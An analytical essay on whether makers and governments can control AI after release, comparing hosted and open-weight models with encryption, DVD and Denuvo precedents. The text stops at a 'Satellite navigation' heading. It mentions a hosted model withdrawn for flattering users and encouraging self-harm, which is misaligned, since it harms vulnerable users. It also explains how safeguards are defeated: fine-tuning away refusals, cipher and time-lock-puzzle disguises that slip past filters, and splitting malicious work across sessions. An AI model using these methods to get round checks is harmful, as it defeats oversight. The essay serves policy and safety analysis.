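# Controlling general-purpose technologies after release: makers, governments and the durability of AI safeguards

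## What it means to control a technology after release

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of an economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts others to invent things that build on it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed this definition in the mid-1990s, and Bresnahan's *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (2012) gives much the same one. Computers fit it because banks, hospitals and farms depend on them, their chips have grown faster for decades, and much of what people now do with them, such as spreadsheets, web search and online shopping, came from people other than the inventors of the first machines. Electricity is another standard example, and AI looks like one too.

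A maker who wants to forbid some uses of such a technology has to know what the uses will be, and many of them wait on inventions that strangers have yet to make. Bresnahan has a small model of this ignorance. Suppose invention A costs r to develop and is worth V(A) to its inventor on its own. Suppose also that a different invention, B, would create extra value V(A,B) if someone combined it with A, and that A's inventor would collect a share s of that extra value. The inventor's expected gain is then

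V(A) − r + s × k × V(A,B)

where k is the inventor's estimate of the chance that a suitable B exists and will turn up in a search. In office computing, Bresnahan argues, k has usually been low in advance, because knowledge of what an insurer or a laboratory could do with a new machine sits inside other firms. It rises once one of the two inventions is on the market and the other inventor can look at it. Bresnahan is writing about profitable uses and the incentive to invent, but there is no obvious reason why harmful uses should be easier to foresee. And if makers learn what a technology is good for largely by selling it, they learn it through the same act that puts the technology in other people's hands.

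### Weights, and who holds them

A current AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the network gets an example wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

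Training a model produces a set of numbers, called weights, that fits in computer files. Anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run the model, which means giving it an input and getting an output back, without the training data, the training budget or the maker's consent. They can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data to alter the weights. A clinic might fine-tune a model on X-ray images, or a university on a language that the maker neglected. Fine-tuning is far cheaper than the original training. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported bill of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model.

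Control over an AI model after release depends a good deal on who has the files containing its weights. The maker of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers controlled by itself or a contracted cloud company, and users send requests over a network. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Access varies within both categories. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and services that let customers fine-tune a hosted model, to releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights.

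A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, describes the staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 model. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider hosted access, and published the weights last. It could have stopped at any of the earlier stages.

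### One request, two routes

Suppose someone plans to attack a hospital with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and wants help writing it. There are several control points between the request and the attack, places where somebody can still allow, refuse, watch or stop the use.

Suppose the person uses a hosted model. The maker can ask for identification before opening an account, or refuse to open one. On the maker's servers, a classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers) can block the person's request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse, because the maker has trained it to decline harmful requests. Another classifier can check any answer the model gives. If the person gets past all of this with a jailbreak, an input that defeats the safeguards, the maker can still record the exchange,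 close the account and fix the weakness for every user at once. The cloud company can cut off service, and a government with jurisdiction over either company can issue orders to it.

Makers do use the last of these powers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found its April 2025 update excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. With a hosted model, several people have the chance to say no, but that does not make the model safe. Tse and colleagues point out that customers can override safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some hosts sell.

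If the same person chooses an open-weight model, the website hosting the weights can take them down, but that does little if copies exist elsewhere. An ordinary computer can run a small model, while the largest models need rented machines, which makes the cloud company a control point if it checks what its customers run. The maker may have supplied classifiers with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch them on, and Casper and colleagues call disabling them trivial. Refusal training is built into the weights, so the model may well refuse at first. The person can then fine-tune the refusals away or download a copy from someone who has already done it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

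After that, the maker has no account to close or usage records to read. OpenAI also publishes an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI cannot do to those copies what it did to GPT-4o. Only the hospital's own security staff and the police can still stop the attack.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem of when to control a technology is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to the reconstruction of his argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know the harms exist or are coming and can change the technology to avoid them. Collingridge thought these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. The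 blog Technology Liberation Front (2018) quotes the best-known statement of the problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government or a manufacturer could have altered its design with little trouble, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but by then the car had become hard to alter. According to Croy, Collingridge's reason was that technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, stresses the political reason that companies and users who profit from a technology come together to defend it.

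Open-weight models worsen both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. Their effects are harder to foresee because others can fine-tune them, so the model people run may differ from the one its maker tested before release. They are also harder to control later. Collingridge expected late control to be expensive and slow, but no one can recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people discover a mistake quickly and can undo it cheaply. Hosting a model meets that test far better than releasing its weights, as the GPT-4o episode suggests. But Collingridge also recommended keeping several options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large units with specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers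 cite the dilemma and neglect the rest of his argument, including this advice. An economy that rents all its AI from a handful of data-centre owners fits his warning fairly well, so a supporter of open weights could cite the same book.

Croy has a more basic objection. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and if early harms are unpredictable, nobody can say how much of that ability is worth buying. He answers that prediction is never quite so hopeless, since people could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than anyone could forecast those of the automobile in 1908. This seems right for AI too, but more so for some harms than for others. Hospitals already know what ransomware does to them, whichever tool the attacker used to write it. Harms that depend on abilities no model yet has are harder to predict, and are closer to the case of the automobile in 1908.

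### Losing control, and how much of it

Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and later chief executive of Microsoft AI, takes a bleaker view of what makers can do. In *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*, an extract from his book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman (2023) writes that makers "quickly lose control over the path their inventions take" after release. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted it for music. Gutenberg wanted to make money printing Bibles, but his press helped bring on the Reformation.

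Suleyman's two stories show convincingly how badly inventors foresee things. They are weaker evidence about control, because in neither, as he tells it, does the inventor try to block a particular use and fail. People have tried this with other technologies, including encryption and satellite navigation, with mixed results. Suleyman does not conclude that restriction is hopeless. He defines "containment" broadly, as the ability to limit a technology or even close it down at any stage. In most cases, according to a passage of the book on LibraryThing's *Mustafa Suleyman* page, it means something more modest, such as stopping one use or denying access to harmful actors. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reports that he likes the example of passenger aircraft, which are very safe under a very strict licensing regime.

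The record of other technologies supports a modest definition of control, under which reducing harm counts even if much of it remains. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives estimates of yearly deaths in the United States from respiratory illness due to coal-fired power: 23,600 in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. It credits the fall to tighter controls. These came late, when coal was already deeply entrenched, and most of the deaths continued. If only complete success counted as control, they would be a failure despite preventing more than ten thousand deaths a year.

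The same article explains why aviation and nuclear power have gone better than Collingridge feared. The risk is concentrated in a limited number of facilities or standardised designs, competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Hosted models share much of this, but published weights share little, and the article places "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage. It also qualifies its success stories by noting that responding after harm occurs works only where the damage is not sudden or irreversible.

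### Four questions in place of one

Whether anyone can control a technology after release therefore has no single answer, and it helps to ask four narrower things.

How hard it is to restrict a technology depends on which use the restriction targets. Blocking requests for working ransomware is a smaller task than removing a model's skill at finding software flaws, which attackers and defenders both need. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether makers can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

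Whether a control works depends partly on whom it has to stop, since a casual user, a skilled individual, a company and a state have very different means. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the main download sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but that motivated ones can still find a copy. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse open weights by their means, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to actors with resources comparable to the developer's. They add that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, after which ordinary users benefit from the team's skill. A safeguard that only a few people can remove may therefore fail completely if they are willing to share the result.

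A safeguard's durability is the amount of time, money, skill or retraining needed to make it stop working. It can be measured in hours, dollars or training examples. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a maker of open weights can aim for is to make the work sufficiently onerous. The usefulness of the resulting delay depends on what defenders do with it. A month is enough if a hospital can repair its systems in a week, but not if the repair takes a year.

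Controls can also hinder people with legitimate purposes. The hospital's security staff, for example, may want a capable model to search their own systems for weaknesses, and may need to run it on their own machines because patient records cannot leave the building. A model that refuses all questions about ransomware is less useful to them, and one that runs only on someone else's servers may be no use at all.

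## Why general-purpose systems resist limits on their use

The hospital's security staff are worse off whenever a safeguard misclassifies their work as an attack. An older, broader argument about computers is that limiting one use of a machine that can run any program either spoils other uses or takes control of the machine away from its owner. The science-fiction writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2012) made this argument forcefully in *Lockdown*, an essay that grew out of a talk to a hackers' conference in Berlin.

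### Wheels, cars and computers

Doctorow starts by describing how legislators judge whether a rule makes sense. If someone told them that bank robbers always escape on wheels and asked them to do something about it, they would decline, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everybody except robbers. If the same person asked for a ban on hands-free phones in cars, they might well agree, since a car without the phone is still a car. Legislators conclude from such cases that they can remove a feature from a complicated, special-purpose product without ruining it, and most of the time they are right.

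Doctorow argues that a computer belongs with the wheel, even though it seems to pass this test because it is complicated and appears to have separate features for spreadsheets and games. A program is a list of instructions, and a computer carries out every list with the same few basic operations, so there is no games part for the manufacturer to leave out. He writes that we do not know how to build a computer that runs any program "except for some program that we don't like".

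Doctorow argues that a limited computer is an ordinary one with extra software that overrides the owner's commands. That software has to hide or resist removal, or the owner would delete it. Sony put a program on 6 million audio CDs that secretly installed itself, blocked attempts to read the sound files, and altered the operating system to hide itself. Nintendo's 3DS games console checked for changes to its built-in software and disabled itself if it found any. Doctorow expects every attempt to control computers to end in hidden software of this kind, and every attempt to control the internet to end in surveillance and censorship.

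Doctorow's technical claim is stronger than his forecast that bans will be "wholly ineffective". He bases the forecast on the copyright wars, where one person who breaks a lock can give the unlocked song to everyone else. Not all harms spread that way, and a lock that stops most people may be worth having if each attacker has to break it again. Doctorow also admits that some programs will frighten even him, so he accepts that there is something to control. He demands that owners be able to see what their machines are doing and stop it. A hospital that lets only approved programs run on its own computers meets that demand.

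### Why people may choose the lock

In *The Generative Internet* (2006), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain worried that many owners would make a similar choice and that everyone would be worse off as a result. He calls a technology generative if large, varied and uncoordinated groups of people can use it to produce unprompted changes. A technology is more generative the more effort it saves, the more tasks people can adapt it to, and the easier it is to master and to obtain. Paper does well on adaptability, mastery and access. An aeroplane saves a great deal of effort, but it is expensive, hard to fly and good for little except transport. At the time, Zittrain found it difficult to name anything more generative than the personal computer connected to the internet.

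The same openness lets in harmful software. Zittrain argues that as long as an operating system allows people to run code from strangers, some will run malicious code, even if individual bugs are fixed. He expected viruses and identity theft to push ordinary users towards devices that do less and fail less often.

Zittrain (2008), in *The Future of the Internet*, contrasted the Apple II computer with the iPhone. Apple's founders had only hunches about how people would use the Apple II, and buyers were free to use it in other ways. The first iPhone, thirty years later, ran only software that Apple had chosen. Apple then announced that outsiders could write programs for it if they registered and distributed them through Apple's store. Zittrain feared that governments would take an interest in such a control point. Police had already obtained warrants to remotely switch on the microphones of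 in-car assistance systems and listen to passengers, and he expected authoritarian states to find similar opportunities.

He was right that people would accept a controlled device. But outsiders wrote an enormous range of programs for the iPhone, so a machine can have a gatekeeper and remain fairly general. Hosted AI models are similar, since other companies can build products on them while the maker controls access. An open-weight model is closer to the Apple II. Zittrain looked for something in between, such as a computer that its owner could switch between a "safe" mode and an "experimental" one for unfamiliar code.

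### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice, an American mathematician, proved in his doctoral dissertation of 1951 that no tool can tell a gatekeeper, for every program, whether it will ever do some forbidden thing, if the tool must always finish and always be right. His theorem covers any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

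Suppose a tool could tell whether any given program will ever encrypt the user's files. For any program P, someone could write a program Q that runs P inside a sealed simulation and encrypts the files if and only if P finishes. The tool's verdict on Q would then reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the tool cannot exist.

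This still leaves a gatekeeper several options. It can accept only the programs it can prove harmless. This keeps out every harmful program, but it also rejects many good ones that it can't prove safe, and programmers have to write in a style it can follow. A gatekeeper can also look for a fixed pattern in a file, which is roughly how some copiers and image programs recognise banknotes. Or, instead of predicting what a program will do, it can watch the program run and stop it when it tries to encrypt the files.

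Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, since it assumes unlimited memory. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues concede this in *LLM Censorship* (2023), but they point to virus detection as evidence that judging programs by their behaviour is hard in practice too, especially when the people who wrote them are trying to avoid detection. Their point seems fair, though people still find virus scanners worth paying for despite their imperfections.

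### Two proofs about AI filters

Makers of hosted models face the gatekeeper's problem with text. Their classifiers make errors at measurable rates, and Glukhov and colleagues asked whether a perfect filter is possible even in principle. Models can write programs, and Rice's theorem implies that no filter can correctly judge every program by its effects. Glukhov and colleagues also proved a second result that holds for answers of limited length, so it avoids the objection about memory.

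It rests on three assumptions. The model can follow a user's instruction to rewrite its answer by any reversible rule, such as a cipher. The user may know how to reverse the rule when the filter does not. And a disguised version of a forbidden answer counts as forbidden if the recipient can undo the disguise. Let S be the set of all possible answers up to some length, and P the set that the filter permits. Then

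P = ∅ or P = S

which means that the filter has to block everything or nothing. To see why, suppose that it permits some answers and forbids others. Pick a permitted answer x, a forbidden answer y, and a reversible rule g that turns y into x. A user who receives x and knows how to reverse g can recover y, so x should have been forbidden after all. The filter sees only x and has no way to tell.

The argument depends heavily on the third assumption. By that standard, a filter should block a weather report because two people might have agreed on a code in which the report stands for a piece of ransomware. Attackers seldom know the model's answer in advance, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, so they would have to rely on a general-purpose disguise. Text in cipher usually looks like gibberish, which a cautious filter can refuse. The first assumption has held up better. In 2023 the researchers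 warned that models made too many mistakes to satisfy it reliably without added tools, but models have since become far more capable.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a weakness that users can exploit without disguising their requests. A user may be able to collect harmless-looking parts in separate conversations and put them together, which a filter that judges each conversation alone will not detect. Their example is ransomware, whose individual functions can be harmless. The user must already know how the parts fit together, which rules out many novices. As a defence, they suggest letting the model accept and return only pre-approved text. The model would then be little more than a large lookup table, and checking every combination of entries could take an unreasonable amount of work.

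Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, deal with the case where the disguise does not look like gibberish. They use a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set and slow to solve. The setter multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, picks a random number r and a large number t, and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

or the remainder when n divides that enormous power of r. Anyone who does not know p and q has to square r, then square the result, and so on t times, and cryptographers assume that extra computers cannot speed this up. The setter knows the primes, so can replace 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) and get the answer almost at once.

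In this construction, an attacker encrypts a forbidden request with a key derived from the puzzle's answer, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the apparently random word choices of an ordinary-looking message. A model that can run t steps solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with much less computing time cannot distinguish the message from an innocent one.

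The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, and that the filter is significantly faster than the model and cannot see the model's weights while it works. Ball and colleagues prove that for any source of innocent messages, there is some model that no fast filter can protect, but the one they construct searches its input for hidden puzzles, which they admit may be contrived. Other versions of the proof cover slower and more powerful filters, but in those the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use. Another of their theorems covers filters on answers, even filters with more computing time than the model, but there they construct the standard of harm as well as the model.

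They defend the exercise by citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency system Ethereum, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. The warning is reasonable, although many theoretical flaws are never exploited. They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe. This matters more to regulators and business customers, who may not have that access, than to the maker, who does.

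Both proofs are worst-case results, which establish that a request the filter will miss can exist. They do not estimate how much time or skill someone would need to find such a request for an ordinary filter, or how often one would come up by accident. A filter that a novice defeats in an afternoon and one that withstands a skilled team for months can be equally imperfect in this sense. Telling them apart requires attacking both and recording the time and money spent. The proofs do give good reason to distrust a maker who promises a perfect filter on a fully general model.

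### One flaw, two uses

Even a filter that fully understood every answer would have trouble with some requests, because the same answer can help both attackers and defenders. Suppose the hospital uses a program to display scans. Each scan file records its length, and the program sets aside that much memory and copies in the data without checking that it fits. Someone asks a model to look for flaws, and the model reports the missing check. A programmer can use that answer to add the check, but an attacker can use it to make a file whose extra data spills into neighbouring memory and takes over the program.

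OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* illustrates the problem with such a request, "find vulnerabilities in my code". OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* adds that attack and defence often draw on the same knowledge. That knowledge is also hard to remove. According to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* (2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, regards finding flaws in old code as a fundamental feature of modern models that they cannot easily "unlearn". This is roughly what one would expect, since a model that reads code well enough to improve it will also detect its flaws.

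The two uses separate later, because an attacker still has to turn the flaw into a working attack and aim it at somebody. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* shows that the company sets its limit at about that point. Users in the scheme can have the model review code, analyse malware and check that a repair works. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to try an attack on a live machine, and it offers instead to help check systems that the user owns.

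Hospitals hire testers to break into their systems, and a tester with permission takes many of the same steps as a criminal. In such cases the content of a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it, so the decision depends on who is asking. OpenAI has a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for approved work of this kind.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) would extend this approach to other fields. Its opening example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher could need the answer, and the paper places such questions in a grey zone between clearly harmless and clearly harmful. It proposes that only verified users should receive answers that could be used for either good or harm. The paper calls this a high-level proposal, so its title is optimistic. Verification can reduce the number of honest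 users who are refused, but only where a host can check identities.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue more broadly in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output is safe usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, may contain only a polite reminder about a deadline, with the malicious part on the web page or in the attachment. A model could refuse to write all such emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse, which is nearly the same as Doctorow's argument about the wheel.

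They would put most defences where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also think a host can detect misuse more easily afterwards, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, whereas a filter has to allow or block each request as it arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed sexual images of adults made without consent too, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether someone has consented. Many makers refuse all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept this as worthwhile because losing those uses matters much less than losing email would.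 Their correction gives a better rule than their title does, which is that a maker can sensibly block an ability, even without knowing each user's purpose, if the harm is serious and few people have a good use for it.

Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor never called work on models useless, so the disagreement is over how many abilities call for safeguards in the model itself. Biological weapons are the hard case. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the information is already on the internet, that the laboratory work is the difficult part, and that most of a would-be attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology. Even if all of that is true, a safeguard that let most of the questions through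 could still help if it withheld the one or two answers that the attacker could not easily find elsewhere and that few other people need.

The argument that models lack the context to recognize misuse has weakened since March 2024, when people mostly asked them for pieces of text. Someone who now tells an AI agent to write a phishing email, build the fake login page and send the link has revealed the whole fraud to the model. A careful criminal can split the job across separate sessions, but then has to do more of the work by hand.

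### Are computers becoming less general?

All of this depends on computers being general-purpose machines, and there is evidence they are becoming less so. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe a shift from universal processors, which do every kind of calculation reasonably well, to specialised ones that do a few kinds much faster. If computers were becoming more like cars, legislators might be able to remove features after all.

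Thompson and Spanuth identify an economic cause. A specialised chip costs a lot to design, and while universal processors were improving by 48% a year, a buyer could wait for the next one instead. They calculate that, at that rate, a chip 100 times faster than a universal processor had to sell about 83,000 units to repay its extra cost. At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, it needed only about 15,000. For a chip twice as fast, the figure fell from about 1,000,000 to 81,000. Many more uses can now justify a chip of their own, and AI was among the first to switch, moving to graphics processors.

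Thompson and Spanuth do not expect computers as a whole to lose any abilities. The specialised chips they describe handle particular kinds of arithmetic, which can serve very different purposes. A graphics processor, for example, does much the same multiplications for a model that reads X-rays as for one that writes ransomware. The hardware has become more specialised while the models that run on it have become more general, so Doctorow's problem has moved from the computer to the model.

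Software can now change what many everyday products do. Doctorow's example is radio. Regulators used to rely on a radio keeping the properties it had when it left the factory. But the owner of a software-defined radio can turn it from a baby monitor into an air traffic controller's transmitter by loading a different program, so American regulators considered requiring locked-down computers inside such radios.

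Specialisation may still help governments in another way, because chip factories have become so expensive that few companies can build the most advanced ones. Thompson and Spanuth count 25 manufacturers with leading-edge factories in 2002–2003 and four by 2014–2016. A government that can influence those companies has some say over who gets the chips, but very little over what the owners run on them.

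## Earlier attempts: encryption, copy protection, satellite navigation and banknote detection

Companies and governments were trying to block particular uses of widely available technologies long before AI models became a concern. Since 1990 they have tried it with encryption software, satellite navigation, DVDs, computer games, photocopiers, graphics cards and, in 2026, 3D printers. Some of these limits failed within hours, and one is still in use after more than twenty years.

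### The argument over technology bans

The philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If he is right, all attempts to restrict a technology will eventually fail. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg compares this "technology completion conjecture" with the history of bans and finds a mixed record. Decades of effort have not stopped the production of recreational drugs, and prosecutions have not ended file sharing. But the music industry kept digital tape recorders that could make high-fidelity copies away from consumers, and governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle.

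Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body decides on the ban and enforces it. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the rewards are high, or when many parties have a say. He adds that none of the bans he examined worked completely.

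This is a sensible list, but some of the successes are less impressive than they look. Sandberg himself thinks the ban on human reproductive cloning has held because hardly anyone wants to do it, and the treaty against weather warfare forbids something that armies still cannot do usefully. The failures he lists are also debatable. He puts margarine among the less successful bans, yet by his own dates Canada prohibited it from 1886 to 1949. Bostrom's conjecture is of little help with cases like this because it concerns what happens eventually, and a government may care a great deal whether that means a month or sixty years.

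Most of Sandberg's examples are attempts to suppress a whole technology. AI safeguards usually aim only to block some uses of a technology while leaving it in use. His one example of this kind is a 2006 US law that stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Gamblers could still get around the law, but it prevented a large American market from growing.

### Encryption

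Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home but needed a government licence to export strong encryption, which the government classed as a munition until 1996. The export controls were meant to keep foreign messages readable to American intelligence agencies.

The export rules depended on the length of the key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so an attacker who tries them one after another needs about 2^(n−1) attempts on average. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using some 250 workstations. A 128-bit key, which Netscape offered in the American version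 of its web browser, has 2^88 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that let ordinary people use strong encryption for their email. Copies reached the internet and, almost immediately, other countries. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in early 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, since the government did not try to license the export of books.

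In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that telephones carry the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to decrypt a chip's calls, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the encryption but block police access with less than an hour of computing. The scheme was also voluntary, so a criminal could buy a different product. Few people wanted a phone whose calls the government could decrypt, and the project had ended by 1996.

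Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without a licence, challenged the export rules in court. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), two of three appeal judges held that the rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the case is weaker precedent than people sometimes suppose, including on whether model weights are protected speech. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a single review.

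Foreign competition had made the old rules hard to defend. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the average quality was comparable to that of American products. They also reprint a report to the government that describes Brokat, a German company that could offer banks stronger encryption than exported Netscape or Microsoft browsers had. Brokat took half of the European market for internet banking software and then expanded into other kinds of electronic commerce.

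The 1999 survey by Hoffman and colleagues listed encryption products, but did not measure how many people used them or how many more products there would have been without export restrictions. It therefore cannot support the claim by Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, that it showed the restrictions did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the restrictions, also paid for part of the survey. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1996 government study that found that American software still dominated world markets, and that the restrictions may have discouraged its makers from improving its security.

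That last finding was good news for an intelligence agency. Anyone abroad who looked for strong encryption could get it from 1991 onwards, but most people used the encryption that came with their browser, which was weak until about 2000. The controls therefore had some success against careless adversaries but failed against careful ones, and they left honest foreigners with poor security. Some of the harm came much later. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into falling back on the old export-strength keys, which programmers had never removed.

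Foreign alternatives are still available. In *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*, Schneier (2016) counted 865 products from 55 countries including the United States, 546 of them foreign. He argued that a new American law requiring police access would just send people to foreign products. The foreign total is lower than in 1999, but Schneier says the list is incomplete, so the lower count is not good evidence of a decline.

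### DVDs and computer games

Film studios and electronics companies built copy protection into DVD players. They encrypted the films and gave the keys only to manufacturers who signed a licence promising, among other things, not to build players that copied discs. The system used 40-bit keys, the length that American companies could easily export. In October 1999, about three years after the first players went on sale, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, Jon Lech Johansen, published DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. He had written it with two people he knew online. The studios could not switch to a better system without making every existing player unable to play new films.

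DVD encryption still had some legal value after it was broken. American law forbids tools that get around copy protection, and in 2000 a judge ordered a hackers' magazine to stop distributing DeCSS. Later rulings stopped companies from selling DVD-copying software in shops. But Johansen was acquitted in Norway, and anyone who wanted his program could find it. The law worked best against businesses, because they could be located and had assets to lose.

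Denuvo, a system that many publishers build into their PC games, has a more limited purpose. It checks that a copy belongs to a paying customer and makes the game's code hard to alter, and publishers mainly want it to survive the first weeks of sales. The economist William Volckmann measured what those weeks are worth by comparing when different games lost their protection. According to heise's *Games*, he studied 86 Denuvo games that came out on the Steam store between September 2014 and the end of 2022. WN Hub's *Study* (2024) gives his estimates of the revenue a publisher loses, as a share of what the game would otherwise have earned:

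| When pirates break the protection | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| Release week | about 20% |
| Six weeks after release | 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | near zero |

A rough calculation shows why the loss falls so fast. Suppose that piracy takes a fixed fraction d of all sales after the break, and let R(T) be the share of a game's revenue still to come T weeks after release. The loss is then

L(T) = d × R(T)

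At release all the revenue is still to come, so R(0) = 1 and d is 20%. A loss of 5% at six weeks then implies that R(6) is 25%. The game has already made three-quarters of its money by then, so a lock that fails at six weeks has still protected most of the revenue.

Volckmann's estimates depend on the assumption that the timing of the breaks was close to random. If pirates tended to attack games whose sales were about to fall anyway, he would wrongly attribute the fall to piracy. He checked whether features such as price and user ratings predicted an early break and found none that did, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. He also thinks there is little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, and TechSpot reports that Ubisoft, Electronic Arts and other large publishers remove it after the launch period.

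Denuvo's protection has lasted for very different lengths of time. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, the first version held for about a month in 2014 and the next for about a year and a half. By 2017 pirates were breaking games on the day of release. Between 2020 and 2025 apparently only two people were working on breaking it, one after the other, and most games stayed protected. Then a group called MKDev published a new kind of bypass in December 2025, and pirates used it on *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of the game's release. To use the bypass, players must switch off many of Windows' security features.

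So Denuvo's durability has depended partly on how many capable people chose to attack it, and the arrival of one new team ended five years in which it had worked well. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that in September the company sued a person known only as voices38, who replied on Reddit that everything would continue as normal. The lawsuit may have worried others more. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a group using the newer bypass shut down after a member cited legal action as a concern.

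Copy protection subjects paying customers to online checks and activation limits. Many complain that it slows their games, though Denuvo denies that its software is responsible. A protected game may also stop working if the company ever turns off its servers.

Temporary copy protection suits games unusually well because most of the harm from piracy comes soon after release. But an AI model's help with a biological weapon is still harmful twelve weeks after the model's release.

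### Satellite navigation

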